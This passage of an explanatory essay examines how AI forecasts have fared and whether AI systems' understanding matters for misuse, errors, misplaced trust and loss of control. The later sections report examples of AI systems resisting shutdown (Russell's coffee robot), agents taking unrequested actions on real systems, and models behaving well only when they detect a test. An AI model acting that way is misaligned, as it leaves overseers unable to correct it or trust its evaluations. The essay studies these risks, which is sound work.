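According to the talk, everything except the chess was still "nowhere near". This remained true of the theorem for about five years, until a model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

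Simon had evidence for his optimism. In the speech, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he mentioned programs that designed electric motors, played a fair game of checkers and composed music, and he extrapolated from the speed of progress. He took a few early successes as typical of what would follow, just as others had made the mistake Turing described by taking the limits of early machines as typical. When a philosopher emailed him in 1998 to ask for a reference, Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He must have been judging them by their direction, since they had missed their date by decades.

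In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not in 1985 and still cannot.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to much of today's AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 hospitals in the United States were still short of radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Programs had become good at finding many things in scans. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, combine the images with the patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors, so a forecast about one task was not a reliable forecast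 for the whole job.

### What forecasters expect now

Recent evidence suggests that experts can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with very good forecasting records about AI progress. In its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute judged from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

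Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, seem to point the other way. In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put the arrival of "weakly general AI" in August 2028, which was later than the 2025 forecast despite a year of rapid progress. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a maths exam for school leavers, score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The date therefore depends partly on when somebody tests one system on all four. Forecasters may have moved it because they expect that testing to happen later, or because they have become less optimistic about AI, and we can't tell which from the date alone.

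The institute's finding has a similar limit. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century, and the survey's definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Someone could underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about that date, because AI can score well on a test long before it can do a job, as with radiology.

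### Why nobody should count up the failures

The forecasts here are famous ones, not a random sample, so they can't be used to judge which side has the better record. People remember forecasts that failed badly, and whoever compiles a list often wants one side to look foolish.

The record of past claims can also make sceptics look less accurate than they were. A prediction that machines will do something "within ten years" can be checked after ten years, but a claim that they will "never" do it has no date, so events can only prove it wrong. Suppose that sceptics make 100 "never" claims, of which 90 are true and 10 are false. If machines do all ten of the things wrongly ruled out over the next fifty years, the record will show ten failed claims, no successful ones and 90 that look undecided, although the sceptics were right nine times out of ten. A fairer comparison needs forecasts that people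 write down in advance, with a date and a way of scoring them. The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus collect such forecasts.

### What a passed test refutes

Even when a machine does what somebody said it couldn't, people may disagree about what that proves. The reasoning behind the Winograd test was roughly this:

1. Answering these questions takes common sense.
2. Machines have no common sense.
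3. So machines can't answer these questions.

Machines' success on the pronoun questions showed that the conclusion was false, so at least one of the premises was false too. The scores alone don't show which. Kocijan and colleagues gave up the first premise. They say they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, machines must too. Someone else could keep that premise and conclude that machines have some common sense after all.

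The lower scores in Elazar's experiments are a good reason to give up the first premise, at least for the models of 2019. But if a sceptic gives it up only because a machine has passed the test, no evidence could count against the second premise. Turing expected something like this. He thought that if you explained how a machine did one of the things on his list, people would be unimpressed, because they would find any mechanical method "really rather base".

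A sceptic can avoid this by saying beforehand what would count. Kocijan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that better tests of common sense might ask a system to read a long document and answer open questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. People now use language models for both every day. The models still make mistakes, so these tests don't settle the matter. But someone who still thinks machines have no common sense should be able to say which mistakes show it.

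## Does it matter for future risk whether AI systems understand?

People who say that computers only analyse often mean it as reassurance, since a machine that understands nothing doesn't sound like much of a threat. Written out in steps, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. AI systems only analyse.
2. A system that only analyses cannot make plans or deal with situations that nobody foresaw.
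3. A machine would have to do both to be seriously dangerous.
4. So AI systems are not seriously dangerous.

Few people spell it out so fully. In a related book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a complex system, that nobody has the mathematics to model such systems, and that engineers therefore cannot build a machine to match it.

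### Testing the steps

The conclusion follows only if "only analyses" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both steps true. If it means that a system has no experience, or no connection to the things its data are about, step 1 may be true, but step 2 doesn't follow. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program experiences anything, yet it plans by comparing long sequences of moves and handles positions that have never come up before.

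Suppose instead it means that a system cannot plan or handle the unforeseen. Step 2 is then true by definition, but step 1 becomes testable, and recent tests count against it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and planned its moves. Current systems still fail at many planning tasks, but step 2 applies only to systems that cannot plan at all.

The argument is strongest on the model-based account of understanding. A system that doesn't internally represent how the parts of its subject relate should do worse when something unexpected happens, as the taxi-route models did when researchers forced detours. But such understanding comes in degrees, and a system with an incomplete picture of computer networks may still know enough to break into one.

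A simpler problem with step 3 is that a person can do the planning and use the machine for the rest. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* suggests the extreme case of somebody connecting a pattern-recognition system to a nuclear arsenal. Even people who accept step 1 can reject the conclusion. Another post there, *Why some people believe in AGI but I don't*, argues that AI won't get past pattern recognition in the foreseeable future, however much money people spend on it, but its author tells a reader that the dangers of current AI are real.

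### What AI researchers said in 2022

In February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences and the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes the first 11 interviews as paid conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates set out reasons for concern about long-term risks.

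Gates asked researchers whether people would ever build AI that could replace all current jobs, for example a "CEO AI" that could run a company. The researchers then had to imagine telling the CEO AI to maximise profits without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates asked whether such a system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, whether that would be dangerous, and whether the system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down.

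At some point in the conversation, 73 researchers said that such general AI would come, and 30 said that it would not. Some people said both, and nine of the 30 sceptics eventually estimated when it would arrive. The sceptics' most common reason for saying "never" was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress, which better supports "not yet". Fifty-five researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions at least once, while 40 rejected it or gave some other answer.

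Researchers who accepted the arguments for risk usually also expected general AI to arrive. That fits the idea that doubting what AI can do reassures people, but it could also mean that some people are sceptical about everything to do with AI. We can't tell which from the interviews, and the numbers are rough because Gates didn't ask everyone every question and one person labelled most of the answers.

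In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), a computational neuroscientist doubted that AI could generalise but did not conclude that it was safe. The researcher thought general AI was very unlikely with the technology of the time. Image recognition and language systems, the researcher said, broke down as soon as people took them outside the conditions they were built for, and slightly altered pictures could make a network give bizarre answers. The researcher also worried about governments using AI for surveillance and military targeting, and answered "I completely agree" when Gates put the argument about designers' intentions.

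Many of the objections that other researchers raised had nothing to do with understanding. These researchers said that developers would test systems before releasing them, that people would oversee them, or that designers would choose better objectives. *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023), an interactive guide based mostly on these interviews, has separate chapters on when generally capable AI will arrive and whether it will do what people want. Trötzmüller has reservations about the rigour of some of the guide's arguments, but separating the two questions is sensible because a researcher can be sceptical about one and worried about the other.

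### Misuse

Somebody who misuses an AI system supplies the goal and can supply much of the understanding too. If a government tracks its critics with face recognition, the software only has to match faces well enough, and it doesn't need to know what a critic is. This risk depends on the combined ability of the person and the machine, who together form one of the kinds of system that Chen and colleagues distinguish.

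An AI system's weak understanding therefore gives limited protection against misuse. It helps when the system's mistakes make it useless for the job, but a criminal who can recognise the mistakes may try again.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out a limit to how much better understanding can help a system refuse harmful requests. If someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, because the request doesn't contain that information. A human copywriter would have the same trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in the software that scans incoming email. Their argument works well for requests with innocent uses, but it is weaker for requests that are dangerous whoever makes them.

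### Errors in unfamiliar conditions

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American safety investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

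The car was dangerous because it could not handle something its designers had not foreseen, which reverses the reassuring argument. The risk depends on how well a system handles new cases. The model-based account is also relevant, because a system that represented Herzberg as a single object moving steadily across the road would have kept track of her however it classified her. Chen and colleagues note that people often discover such limitations only after serious real-world failures, such as errors in healthcare and legal decisions.

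In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised neural networks, wrote that he didn't think artificial general intelligence was close. But he worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have access to the world. Even rare errors add up when a system is so widely used. If it gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it gives 10,000 harmful answers a day.

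Better systems make fewer of these errors on any given task, so this risk could shrink as AI improves. But it might not, because people also give better systems harder jobs, such as driving, where they can make new errors.

### Misplaced trust

The human operator in Uber's car was supposed to take over if something went wrong, but she was looking at her phone. Investigators blamed her inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works.

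People misplace their trust in a system when they believe it understands more than it does. They can make this mistake under any of the four accounts of understanding. Somebody who thinks a chatbot cares about them is wrong about experience, while a hospital that buys a system because it passed a medical exam may be wrong about ability. Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell warn against this inference from exams in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a discussion published by CITP, a Princeton policy centre. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can lead people to overestimate its understanding further, since the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

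Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus thought experiment, describes a harm of this kind in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so nothing in it warned the reader of a mistake. Bender thinks that talk of AI taking over distracts people from harms like this. She is right that such harms don't require advanced AI, but advanced AI could still bring others.

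In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that some decisions require judgement and wisdom, which calculation can't provide. He wrote that people shouldn't give computers tasks that demand wisdom while nobody knows how to make computers wise. He also thought that some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, should stay with people whatever computers might learn to do.

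The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what current systems do "reckoning", and contrasted it with judgement, which requires caring about the world and taking responsibility for getting it right. He feared that people would use reckoning where judgement was necessary, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect nothing more from each other.

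One objection is that people judge badly too. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict outcomes, such as who will reoffend, at least as well as experts do. But predicting is only part of deciding. If a formula estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a court date, somebody still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to keep the defendant in jail. Weizenbaum and Smith are most persuasive about this kind of decision. Their arguments don't include an estimate of how capable a machine might become, so they are no reason to worry less about the other risks.

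### Loss of control

People would lose control of an AI system if it acted against their wishes and they could no longer correct it or switch it off. Step 3 of the reassuring argument is more plausible for this risk than for the other three, because a system would probably have to plan well and deal with people's attempts to stop it.

An AI system would not have to be conscious to be dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a program that will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to win. Learning that the program would also be conscious would not change the outcome you expect. Russell concludes that competence is what matters. He is surely right about consciousness, but his example assumes that the program is competent. A sceptic who thinks such competence requires understanding,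 in the ability-based or model-based sense, can agree with everything Russell says about the example.

Russell also explains why a competent system might resist people without hating or fearing anything. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off. If fetching coffee is its only goal and it can plan well enough to account for this, preventing people from switching it off becomes part of the plan, which is the incentive Gates asked about.

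*AI risk as a global environmental problem* (Häggström, 2023) quotes a 1951 talk in which Alan Turing assumed only that machines could closely simulate the behaviour of the human mind, not that they would be conscious. He thought that people should then expect the machines to take control at some stage. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also answers the objection that a language model can only write text. He points out that a model that is good at manipulating people wouldn't need a robot, because people can act in the world.

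Other researchers have looked for reassurance in the difference between being intelligent and acting on one's own. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reports that Yann LeCun drew this distinction. Ten years later, the AI researcher Michael Littman told a podcast that "Programs are not in charge, they're programs", according to Amii (2025), an AI institute in Alberta.

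The distinction is sound, but developers now deliberately add autonomy by running models in software that lets them act. In 2026, agents under test took actions nobody had asked for on real computer systems. This shows that people can be nominally in charge of a program without controlling everything it does, though it doesn't show that an agent could permanently escape human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI systems by ordinary means, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and installing a way to stop it. They also doubt that anyone would give real power to a system that interpreted its instructions in absurd ways, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. This is a much better argument for optimism than the claim that AI systems only analyse, and it doesn't depend on any view about understanding.

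This assumes that a system's behaviour in small jobs is a good guide to its behaviour in large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the small jobs and might still fail in the large one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. They and people who worry more probably disagree mainly about whether researchers can solve it in time.

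### Would a system that understood question its goals?

Some philosophers think that real understanding would make an AI system safer. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examine two premises that people often combine to argue that AI could destroy humanity. One is that AI may become far more intelligent than people and escape their control. The other, called the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent system's only goal might be to make paperclips.

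Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The first requires general intelligence of the sort people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A system with general intelligence could ask itself whether the universe needs more paperclips. If a system had only instrumental intelligence, it couldn't ask this, but they see no good reason to expect it to outdo people at everything. They conclude that the argument fails on either reading, though they accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

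One reply is that a system able to question its goal needn't change it. It has to judge the goal by some standard, and if it cares only about making paperclips, the goal will meet that standard. Many people understand the case against something they do and keep doing it. Müller and Cannon's supporters could answer that a sufficiently rational being would recognise what is good and act on it. Philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries, so relying on it would be risky.

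Another reply is that instrumental intelligence may be enough to make a system dangerous. A chess program beats people without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile. If a system were that good at writing software, persuading people and making money, people might lose control of it even if it never evaluated its goals. And a system that did revise its goals might adopt ones that were worse for us.

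### How the risks compare

| Risk | What it depends on | Effect of weak understanding | Effect of strong ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | What a person and a system can do together | Lowers the risk a little | Raises it |
| Errors in unfamiliar conditions | Ability to handle new cases, which a good internal model supports | Raises it | Lowers it for a given task, but people then use the system for harder ones |
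| Misplaced trust | What people believe the system understands | Raises it if the output hides the weakness | Raises it if success at one task makes people expect success at others |
| Loss of control | Ability to plan and to overcome obstacles | Lowers it | Raises it, unless the system's goals are good or people keep effective controls |

None of the four requires a machine to have experiences, although people who wrongly believe a machine has them may trust it too much. If a system's words are not connected to the world, that matters only if it makes the system fail at something.

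The table also shows why the same evidence about ability can mean that some risks are lower and others higher. If developers improve an agent so that it no longer fails when a website changes its layout, it will make fewer mistakes when it books your train tickets, but it will also be more useful to a thief and harder to stop if it starts doing the wrong thing. So if a sceptic proves that today's systems are brittle, that means a higher risk of mistakes but a lower risk of misuse and loss of control.

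### Measuring ability without mentioning understanding

If ability is what matters for most of these risks, it makes sense to measure it directly. The best-known measure of this sort is the time horizon, from METR, the organisation that tested models with the puzzle about the donkey. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

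P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and b sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon is h. For a task of that length, t / h is 1 and the model has a 50% chance of success.

If a model has a horizon of four hours, and b is set to 1 for simplicity, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour and a 20% chance of completing one that takes 16 hours. All these times, including the horizon, measure how long a person would take, and the model may need only a few minutes.

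In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours".

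METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that it often fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, that length has to be extrapolated beyond the data. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that its horizon was long, but an unreliable estimate of the exact length.

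The 50% standard suits some risks better than others. A hacker who can retry many times may accept a tool that works half the time, but a hospital wouldn't. For the model with a four-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes or less. Real results may deviate from the curve at the extremes, but the calculation shows how the same model can be good enough to misuse but too unreliable to trust.

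METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program or a person can score, while much real work doesn't. A long time horizon therefore doesn't prove that a system could run a company or evade its developers. But METR can measure time horizons, and readers can use the results, without deciding whether the model understands software or only analyses it.

### Never, or not yet?

If there were a limit in principle on what machines can do, like the one that rules out perpetual motion machines, some dangers from AI could never arise. An engineering limit may only delay them, as the short range of early aeroplanes delayed long flights until people built better aeroplanes.

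Proof of a limit in principle on AI would be very reassuring, but only if the limit ruled out the abilities that make a system dangerous. Searle's Chinese Room argument wouldn't do that even if it is sound, because the man in the room gives perfect answers without understanding Chinese. Landgrebe and Smith do argue for a limit on ability, but they assume that engineers have to model human intelligence mathematically before they can match it. Developers had no mathematical model of conversation when they trained systems that converse. A machine could also be dangerous without matching people in everything.

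Engineering limits are easier to find. Models' errors build up over long tasks, their weights stay fixed after training, and they are still much less proven in the physical world than on a computer. Each of these limits may delay some dangers, which would give people valuable time to prepare. But developers often work around such limits without removing them. For example, they have partly worked around fixed weights by giving models notes and summaries.

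Nobody knows how long the remaining limits will last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a wide range of outcomes as plausible by 2030. Progress could slow or stop, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

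We can't tell from past progress which of these will happen, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, as the neuroscientist in Gates's interviews pointed out. For example, one ability might start at 1 and double every few months, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. When the first has doubled five times, it is at 32 and the second is at 31. After ten doublings, the first is at 1,024, while the second is at about 506 and slowing down. Someone who measured both after five doublings could hardly have told them apart. The ability with a ceiling still grew about sixteenfold after that point, so even someone who knew it had a limit could not have told from that alone whether the limit was below the level at which the ability became dangerous.
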